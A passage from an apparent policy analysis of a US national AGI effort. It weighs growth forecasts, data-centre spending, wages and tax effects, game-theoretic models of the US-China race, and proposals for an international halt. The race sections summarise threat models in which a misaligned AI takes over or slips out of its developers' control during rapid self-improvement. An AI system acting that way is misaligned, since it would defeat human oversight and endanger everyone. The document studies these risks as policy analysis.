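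The result is also very sensitive to the elasticity, which economists don't know well. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, at which free cognitive labour raises GDP by only 18% if nobody moves. At 0.75, the same change would more than triple GDP. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates fall on both sides of one, and above one there are no bottlenecks in this sense.

The history of computing supports the economists' view. Conversable Economist quotes Charles Jones's comparison, in which a modern desktop computer is about a hundred million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Economic growth stayed near 2% a year throughout that period. But those computers never came close to replacing people across nearly all cognitive tasks, so their record is better evidence about narrow technologies than about AGI.

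Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. Optimists expect the profits from removing the bottlenecks to motivate people to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that if physical work is all that stands between a country and vast wealth, whoever automates it will make a fortune. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) helps clarify when the bottlenecks would persist despite this incentive. When computing power is limited, people can keep essential physical jobs because automating them costs too much. If computing power grew without limit, the bottlenecks would persist only if at least one essential physical task were impossible to automate at any price. It is hard to think of such a task, but a government's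 plans would still be spoiled if automation stayed too expensive for thirty years.

### What the estimates assume

The lowest well-known estimate, made in 2024 by MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, is that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, as Jones and Tonetti report. He counted the tasks that firms could profitably give to AI within ten years and multiplied them by a modest saving on each. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices the same year and estimated 0.7 points. Neither calculation assumed AGI, so even an accurate estimate for ordinary AI could be a poor guide to AGI's effects.

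Korinek and colleagues built a model for comparing such forecasts. They vary how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much each use saves, and how often AI replaces workers rather than helping them. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. The Anthropic Institute, which has a commercial interest in the subject, published the work, but the scenarios cover sceptical views as well as bullish ones.

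Jones and Tonetti look further ahead with two simulations. In one, AI continues the automation that American business has seen since 1950, and in the other, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did.

| Estimate | Effect | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Under 0.1 points a year on productivity growth | Few profitable uses within a decade |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.7 points a year | Different readings of the evidence on uses and savings |
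| Korinek and colleagues, modest | GDP 1.6% higher in 2030 | Slow spread, small savings |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | GDP 8.3% higher in 2030 | In line with bank and consultancy forecasts from 2023 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | GDP 32% higher in 2030, growing 15% a year | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | Incomes 13% above trend in 2060 | Automation continues at its historical pace |
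| Jones and Tonetti, fast | Growth near 10% by 2040, infinite income before 2060 | Machines everywhere improve like computers, and no task stays human |

The OECD's estimates are of the same order as the modest scenario, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's are comparable to the substantial one. GATE, which Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI built in 2025, belongs with the extreme scenario. In GATE, spending on computing power determines how much work AI can do, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Readers who find GATE's results implausible can look for the step in that loop that would fail.

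Research contributes little to growth in Korinek and colleagues' model. Even in the extreme scenario, faster discovery adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because experiments still involve physical work. The paper describes this as a likely lower bound because the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. But with research adding so little, the 15% growth rate comes almost entirely from AI taking over existing cognitive tasks. Growth would presumably fall back when those tasks ran out, unless robots allowed more tasks to be automated.

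Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation is weakened by its reliance on ChatGPT to estimate how quickly firms automated tasks in the past, a step they describe as "heroic". In their baseline, machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points. The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about double the long-run American rate, but the economy has not shown such an acceleration so far.

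US government economists are more enthusiastic but less specific. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, discusses whether AI could have a comparable effect but focuses on what economists can measure today because the future impact is uncertain.

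### What has shown up so far

American spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist and former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data-centre boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending above the earlier trend was worth 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brings the total effect to 0.6%.

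Other estimates are larger. AI News' *White House predicts AI growth with comparison industrial and artificial intelligence revolutions* reports the Council's claim that AI investment raised GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. Imports are the most likely reason this figure is higher. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports an earlier calculation by Furman for the same period, which simply removed technology investment from the total. The newer calculation subtracts imports and accounts for how the rest of the economy adjusts. With the country near full employment, extra demand from data centres pushes interest rates up and holds back other investment, such as housing.

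Furman acknowledges in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to show small responses to any change, so the true effect may be somewhat larger than 0.6%. More importantly, the estimate covers the building of data centres but not what people achieve by using them.

The economic case for AGI depends on productivity gains, and the evidence for them is thin. Furman sees signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Furman guessed in July that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He expected annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to around 2.5%, well short of the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. He also thought that only about a tenth of firms had learned how to get large gains from AI, which leaves plenty of room for improvement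 even if the models stop getting better.

Economists at the Federal Reserve broadly agree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had little effect on aggregate productivity so far, and they think most of the recent pickup began before generative AI spread, but they expect large and lasting effects eventually. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a bleaker estimate from the San Francisco Fed. Labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra inputs can't explain, grew by just 0.07% after adjusting for existing staff and equipment being worked harder.

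Forecasters have been too cautious about AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd and most other forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on GDP by now. The companies' $100 billion is only about 0.3% of American GDP, so even large benefits to their customers would barely show up in the national accounts.

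The bottleneck theory predicts this combination, but the early part of an explosion would look much the same. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulations follow almost the same path for 75 years whether or not growth eventually explodes. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus tested for signs that should appear in ordinary statistics if an explosion were approaching, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for capital. Most of his tests came out negative. Capital's share now looks more promising for the optimists. Jones and Tonetti put it at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023, though most of that rise came before modern AI. Productivity still fails the test. Two or three years of total factor productivity growth above 2% would be much better evidence of an approaching explosion than another AI benchmark record.

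### What an early start is worth

The Council of Economic Advisers argues from history that early leaders pull ahead. Countries that industrialised first grew much faster than the rest, and the gap lasted for generations. But Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) quotes the Council as promising gains to countries that "embrace" AI, and describes the original gap as one between countries that adopted new technology and those that didn't. That is evidence for using AGI early, but it gives no particular reason to invent it.

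The value of a head start depends on how fast AGI makes an economy grow. If AI raises annual growth from 1.5% to 2.5%, which is Furman's guess for productivity growth, a country that gets the benefits two years before a similar country ends up about 2% richer. If growth jumps from 2% to 15%, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the gap is 27%. The gap stays the same size while both countries grow at the new rate, then closes if the later country finishes the same transition.

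Even 2% of US GDP is roughly $670 billion a year, several times the $100 billion a year that Chessen and Martell wanted for their Apollo-style programme. A public programme that brought the benefits forward by two years could therefore pay for itself on quite cautious assumptions about growth. This is the best economic argument for a national effort. Its weakness is that companies already spend so much that a public programme might not speed up progress by that much.

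Moving early also has disadvantages. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's productivity "J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily to reorganise themselves around a new technology and the measured gains come later. Furman told Yicai that some firms are now on the downward part of the curve, paying staff to experiment with AI without getting more output. Latecomers can copy whatever worked, so a head start is worth most if the learning takes years and outsiders can't observe it.

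AGI also has to be cheaper than the alternatives before it makes anyone richer. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, warns that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and could sometimes fail. The harm might come before the wealth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, since someone who breaks a single link, such as the financial system, can damage the whole chain. The growth figures above do not account for catastrophe, and Jones has modelled the trade-off between growth and that risk separately.

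### Wages and profits

Faster growth would not necessarily raise wages. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages elsewhere are 34% higher, because AI makes workers who complement it, such as electricians and carers, more valuable.

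Those figures imply that total pay hardly changes and owners of capital receive the entire gain. An economy that would have produced 100 without AI, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital, produces 132 with it. Workers get 45% of that, or about 59, and owners get about 73.

Over a longer period, workers could do better. In standard models, investors keep building machines until the return on capital falls back to normal, so the gains eventually go to labour, which remains scarce. This holds only while people are still necessary. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero if some tasks always need humans, but rises to 100% if machines can do everything. The bottlenecks that limit growth would also keep wages high, so the conditions that would give a government explosive growth are also those in which most voters' work matters least.

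*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes Pascual Restrepo's model of an economy after AGI, in which wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Total wages are at least as high as before AGI, so workers don't become poorer on average, but labour's share of GDP shrinks towards zero because nearly all the new wealth belongs to whoever owns the computers. Where those owners live and pay tax would then matter a great deal.

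### Building it or buying it

A country that buys AI still gets most of the benefit if the price is low. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, compares AI to the internet, citing research that found large gains for households from online shopping and good connections. Those gains went to users as well as to the owners of internet companies. Competition could keep AI cheap. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. They also say that open models, many of them Chinese, are improving quickly, though few Americans use them yet.

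If a few AI companies can charge high prices, a country is better off if they are based there. American experience offers some support for this. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared, and in his simulation the stock-market boom added about as much to GDP as the data centres did. But share prices can fall, and foreigners own American shares too. Building AGI at home also relies on imports. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra data-centre spending goes abroad, so countries that supply the equipment are already earning a great deal from AI without having a frontier laboratory.

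The greatest potential harm from buying AI is to tax revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that a government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. In the example above, it would have collected 24 without AI. In the extreme scenario it collects about 29, a rise of 20% in an economy that has grown by 32%, because the growth has gone to capital income, which is taxed less. If half of the additional capital income belongs to foreign owners whom the government can't tax, it collects only about 26, and it has many more unemployed people to support. In the modest scenario the effect would be too small to notice.

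The case for building AGI is strong only if AGI shifts a lot of income from labour to capital and AI companies can keep that income instead of losing it to competitors. Nobody has shown that either will happen. The risk of losing access, which the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic demonstrated, also gives other countries a reason to want a supplier they control, but the United States already has the companies. For Washington, a national AGI effort would improve on the present arrangement only if public money produced something private investors wouldn't have paid for anyway.

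## The case that a race defeats its own purpose

Some critics of a national AGI effort accept the main premises of the security case but argue that those premises count against racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about surviving. They argue that a state would have to get past three dangers to win the race: war with a rival, loss of control of the system, and the end of checks and balances at home. They also argue that the larger the assumed advantage, the worse all three become.

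If superintelligence turned out to be weaker than both sides assume, the dangers would be smaller, but so would the reason to race. Supporters of a race therefore can't rebut this argument by saying that critics exaggerate the power of superintelligence.

### Three barriers

Nobody would start a war over a modest lead in AI. But a system that cancelled a country's nuclear deterrent would leave that country at its rival's mercy, and its leaders might prefer to attack first. They would have to do so before the system was finished, since by assumption nobody could resist its owner afterwards. Katzke and Futerman think the leaders would try to keep the attack limited, perhaps using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, in the hope of avoiding full nuclear retaliation.

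Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leading state could avoid an attack by its rivals. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat them. The leader might hide its progress, but its data centres would be so large that this would be hard. Or the rivals might not attack because they expected to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because rivals who can't keep pace by stealing the research are more tempted to attack.

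Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that leaders would be so quick to attack. Politicians who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and a strike might not destroy the programme anyway. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They think the danger would rise if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where many of the most advanced chips come from, more likely to turn into war. These doubts are reasonable, but they do little to support the case for racing, because a Chinese leadership that thinks superintelligence is science fiction isn't racing to build it.

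Transparency, which Kreps relies on in the collection with colleagues, might not reduce tensions either. If the advantage is decisive, a state that can see its rival is six months from victory has a reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on the overall odds of losing control of AI, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes the loss both more harmful and more likely. It would be more harmful because a system that could overpower any army could overpower the army of the country that built it. It would be more likely because rivals would be improving their own AI, so a decisive lead would probably require a sudden jump in ability, with AI improving AI. Methods of control that worked on one generation might fail on the next, and developers would have little time to invent new ones. A state could in theory pull ahead gradually, but they expect its rivals to notice in time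 to steal the research or intervene.

The third barrier is domestic. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and everyone else at home. A coup would become much easier. Racing adds to the risk because it rewards speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public oversight. This should worry Aschenbrenner in particular, because he wants the United States to win to protect democracy. The risk would matter much less to a government that cared only about national power.

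Rendall and colleagues also describe a "triple risk" of being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control. The first two are familiar from past arms races. The third is new, because both countries could lose to the AI. The risk of being overtaken counts against racing only if American racing provokes a Chinese effort that wouldn't otherwise happen, since a country that holds back can be overtaken too. Rendall and colleagues think American racing might do so, because they see little sign that China is racing yet.

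They also respond to Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead would give the United States time to work on safety. For his plan to work, the country would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little evidence that the Trump administration does. That last criticism applies to one administration, but a government starting a project in 2026 can't choose who will be in charge of it.

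Even so, a risk that grows with the potential gains may still be worth taking. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state that fears extinction builds superintelligence anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A Chinese system would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will build it and accept the 10% risk. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese system to below 10% would reverse the decision. The case against racing therefore depends on how each country's choice affects the other's.

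### Changing the racers' payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to the racers and revise it three times. They ask readers to focus more on how the payoffs rank than on their size. The table shows country A's payoffs in each version, and country B's are symmetrical.

| | Racers' view | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
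|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| A races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision lowers the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several separate ways for AI to cause a catastrophe:

- a misaligned system takes over
- someone misuses an obedient one
- a rival starts a preventive war
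- repeated disruptions overwhelm society
- people gradually hand power to machines because competition pushes them to

Solving alignment would directly address only the first of these. The others need laws, treaties and institutions, which take time. A race also makes safety research less useful, because discovering that a model is dangerous does little good if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop. And if racing doubles the pace of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

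These are good reasons to dislike a race, and they make a mutual race a worse outcome than before, but they don't change A's best choice. Racing still gives A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races.

The second revision lowers the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that getting to AGI first would bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is "no longer the dominant strategy", but this is true only of strict dominance. A gets 3 either way if B holds back, but if B races, A still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse for A and sometimes better. In the original game, racing was worth 1 + *p* more than holding back, where *p* is the probability that B races. Now it is worth *p* more, so even a slight chance that B will race is enough to favour racing.

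That calculation treats B's decision as independent of A's, an assumption Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject. They think a country that races convinces its rival that mutual restraint is hopeless and that it must race too, while a country that holds back can still use diplomacy or deterrence to stop its rival. If A's racing would make B certain to race, then racing earns A only 1, and holding back is better as long as the chance that B races anyway is below two-thirds. The argument fails if A's choice has no effect on B.

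Their case therefore rests mainly on a claim about how rivals react. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that unrealistic. It probably is, but a rival may want AGI for reasons other than fear, such as economic growth, and those reasons would remain if Washington held back.

The third revision raises the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and rules that both sides enforce. A now does best by holding back if the other side does. But without a working agreement, two governments that both held back would presumably still get 3, so this revision assumes much of what diplomats would have to achieve.

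### The trust dilemma

After the third revision, the game is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, and defects only if it fears the other will. Katzke and Futerman reach the same kind of game more directly, by giving each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone.

The important difference between the two analyses is how much a solo victory is worth. In the version of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game before the last revision, racing alone is as good as mutual restraint. For Katzke and Futerman it is only a fifth as good, because the winner still has to avoid a war, keep control of its system and preserve its constitution. In their game, a country would therefore hold back if it expected its rival to do so, even if its own racing would not influence the rival. Holding back is better unless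 the rival is more than 89% likely to race, compared with 67% in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final version.

A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, both countries racing or both holding back, because in either case neither gains by changing course alone. Inspections can help them reach the better outcome, in which both hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government wants to cheat even when it knows its rival is complying, so an agreement needs punishments as well as inspectors. An agreement in a trust dilemma mainly needs to reassure each government that the other is complying. Katzke and Futerman add that this reassurance doesn't have to be perfect, since both sides have so much to lose from a race.

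Whether the real situation is a trust dilemma depends on how governments weigh catastrophe against victory. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, models the race as a game that changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma once the chance of catastrophe is high enough. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance is enough. How bad losing would be doesn't affect this threshold, because the threshold depends on whether a country would build superintelligence if its rival didn't, and in that case the country can't lose the race. Fear of losing still makes a country demand more assurance before it trusts its rival.

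One reader of the post objected that leaders may value winning much more than this assumes, since superintelligence might save them from ageing and death. If winning is as good as catastrophe is bad, the required chance of catastrophe rises to 50%.

Researchers at RAND get a similar result from a model they designed to be neutral between the two camps. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries race when the perceived benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste. When the risks are greater, both countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that somebody will build AGI, so cooperation means building it carefully. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse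 and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

Anyone who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is therefore assuming that the danger of catastrophe is small compared with the value of winning. Aschenbrenner may believe that, but the assumption needs a separate argument.

### The case for building no superintelligence for now

Some critics of a race also want a ban on developing superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban that would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, were among those who signed the statement.

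The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, has a more detailed plan. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to find and shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could then halt frontier development, possibly for decades, until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue safely. Barnett and Scher accept that there isn't enough political support for a halt today, so for now they mainly ask governments to make one possible.

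They compare this plan with a US national project and with the current approach of leaving AI mostly to private companies. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
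| Private development, little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |

By these ratings, nationalising the race would reduce the risk that terrorists get powerful AI, because fewer people would have access. But the risks of war and lock-in would rise, and the risk of losing control would stay high. Barnett and Scher think a national project would have to do seven difficult things: stay ahead, keep its technology away from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits in hardware or software, avoid building a misaligned system, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab at home. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, the project would have about a 48% chance of achieving all seven.

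The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ratings for the national project include the ways it could fail, while those for the halt seem to describe one that is already working. A halt would need every country able to build frontier AI to join or submit, inspectors to find hidden projects, and governments to keep enforcing the rules through changes of leadership. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt is hard to implement, delays the benefits of AI and isn't a complete strategy, and that governments could abuse the off switch. A halt that collapsed after ten years might leave the world with much better chips and a sudden race to use them.

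Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a halt would be permanent. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, whatever governments have agreed. If they are right, a halt can still delay superintelligence, but its value depends on what researchers do in the meantime.

A halt could also be in a country's own interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that can either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing country wins, or pause to make their work fully safe. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute. The result depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good a safe victory is. Their formulas give the following ranges for evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build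 superintelligence:

- below about 1.6 times as bad, both countries race
- between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma
- above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does

Anyone who thinks human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good should therefore pause even if the rival races. But the model makes pausing look better than it would be under a real ban, because in the model a country that pauses can still win, with a lower probability. Under the halt that Barnett and Scher want, nobody would win for decades.

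Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing the international safety summits of 2023 and 2024 and the safety institutes that followed. They offer little other evidence about governments. The US government's more recent opposition to new international structures suggests that greater awareness of the risk hasn't yet created much support for a halt.

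### What the racers reply

Advocates of racing have two main objections to restraint. The first is that a rival may exploit it. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a strong objection to a unilateral halt, but Barnett and Scher propose an international one.

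Roussel and colleagues' own model includes a case in which the exploitation happens. Suppose the leading country would win 88% of the time if both sides took equal care, and catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and would rather win safely. The country behind then races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% and exposes the world to the risks of its haste. Even so, pausing is still the leader's best choice. This exploitation happens only when one country is well ahead. If American models lead Chinese ones by only a few months, a race on both sides is the more likely failure.

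The second objection is that refusing to race doesn't make a rival's AI any safer. Tan (2025) formalizes this argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If deploying superintelligence carries a 20% chance of killing everyone and a rival is about to deploy, a country faces the same risk whether it waits for the rival's system or deploys its own first. Its decision therefore depends only on the advantage of winning, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. Tan concludes that even a serious accident wouldn't stop such a race, because being first would be as valuable as before.

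Tan calls the resulting situation a "suicide region", where countries deploy AI even though they expect to be worse off for it. He doesn't recommend that they do so. He also notes that in his model the race has already started, while in Abraham and colleagues' model countries are still deciding whether to begin. If both models are right, fear of catastrophe can prevent a race but can't stop one that is under way.

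The cancellation is exact only if the risk doesn't depend on who deploys or how much they hurry. If beating the rival means skipping tests and raising the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 30%, the extra 10 percentage points don't cancel, and they matter more the worse the catastrophe is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rival's system may be dangerous whatever a country does today, but whether the rival builds it at all could depend on what that country did years earlier.

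Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage they cause and sharing the gains, so that coming second is less frightening. Liability is hard to impose on a superpower, but the racers themselves have suggested sharing, at least with countries that accept American leadership. Sharing would do more to prevent a race if China could count on a share without having to lose first.

Rendall and colleagues draw a different lesson from the risk that a rival's accident could kill everyone, namely that each country has a selfish reason to help its rival avoid one. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States could share alignment methods with China in the same way, without a treaty or inspectors. Sharing them would be worthwhile even if China were already racing, provided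 that they didn't also help it build more powerful AI.

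## The case for spending on adoption instead, and the choice for countries behind the frontier

Some opponents of a national AGI effort think it would waste public money even if it carried no risk of war or accident. They argue that companies are already paying for the research, and that countries have usually gained more from using new technologies than from inventing them. The first objection is about additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without public money.

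### How much a public budget would add

Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026. Alphabet plans up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also counts as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes xAI, for a total of $828 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that the first four companies planned at least $640 billion in January and had raised that to between $720 billion and $740 billion by October. The increase alone is about as large as the $100 billion a year that Chessen and Martell wanted for their Apollo-style programme.

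The projects that advocates like to cite were much smaller:

| | Total cost in today's money | Share of US GDP in the peak year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | About $33 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $150 billion to $309 billion | 0.4% (all of NASA: 0.8%) |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 only | $720 billion to $740 billion | About 2.2% |

The Manhattan figure and the lower Apollo figure come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, raised by about half to account for inflation since 2008. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives the higher Apollo figure, which includes buildings, salaries and overheads and is adjusted for inflation with NASA's price index.

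The 2.2% overstates what the companies spend on AI in the United States, because they also build abroad and Amazon's budget includes warehouses. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives a narrower estimate, with AI-related investment in American data centres at about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026. That is still twice the Manhattan Project's peak share. To adjust for economic growth since the 1960s, *A new accounting for Apollo* (Dreier) calculates that the whole programme would have cost $641 billion at the same share of the 2019 economy. The same share of today's economy would be about $1 trillion, which the four companies would spend in less than a year and a half.

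If Congress spent another $100 billion a year on AI computing, it would raise the four companies' total by about 14%. Their spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier, and at that pace they would add that much themselves in about two and a half months. Some of the public money would also displace private money. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a large government order would partly push up prices or take chips from other buyers. If companies bought 70 cents' worth less for every public dollar, the programme would bring total spending forward by a little over three weeks.

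If AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, a cautious assumption, getting it two and a half months sooner is worth about $70 billion a year, and three weeks sooner about $20 billion, neither of which covers the programme's cost. Both figures also overstate the programme's benefit, because they are based on the assumption that only a lack of money is delaying AGI.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, are more optimistic. They estimated that a national project funded at NASA's peak share of GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year at the time, could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4 by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend. But about one of those two years would come from pooling chips that companies already own under one organisation, which would give the largest project four to five times as much computing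 power. Private budgets have also grown a great deal since that estimate.

A government can therefore speed up development more by concentrating resources than by paying for them. That supports Aschenbrenner's proposal to merge the laboratories, but the merged project would have to take chips away from paying customers, and it would end the competition that led companies to spend so much.

### What only a state can supply

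Government action adds much more where companies lack the authority or financial motive to act themselves. Electricity is the clearest example. Berg and Ho's project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but they estimate that the generating plant would cost only about $8 billion. The main constraint is time, since power stations of more than three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. The government could give the project's orders priority, as the US-China Commission proposed, and could also use the Defense Production Act to requisition power from nearby plants.

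There is also a case for government protection against espionage. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), an opinion piece by the economist Sebastien Laye in the Washington Examiner, describes a workshop where six forecasters and five policy experts considered the government's role in advanced AI. They doubted that the federal government could manage a large project directly, but they saw a clear need for it to help laboratories resist foreign spies. A company that loses its model weights bears only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to pay for defences that would stop a state.

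Safety research has the same problem, because a method that makes everyone's models safer also helps the competitors of whoever paid for it. Such research is cheap by the industry's standards. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-regarded public bodies in the field, started with £100 million.

Procurement gives a government influence without ownership. Armed forces depend on steel, electricity and jet engines, and the US government buys most of these, keeping only the last steps of weapons production secret. It could buy AI in the same way and refuse any system that fails its security tests, although companies with plenty of other customers could reject its terms.

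Public money would make the most difference after a crash. Of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total, all except Microsoft spent more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value on 30 October, partly because investors were worried about this spending. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows the same pressure across a slightly different group that includes Oracle. If lenders pulled back, a government that considered AGI vital could buy half-finished data centres cheaply and keep research teams together. A standby fund would cost little during a boom, although companies that expected a rescue might borrow even more recklessly.

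### Where the money comes from

The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing the United States has to a national AI programme. By July, federal agencies had committed just over $5 billion to it (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*), about as much as the four companies spend in two and a half days. In October, technology firms gave the mission's consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*).

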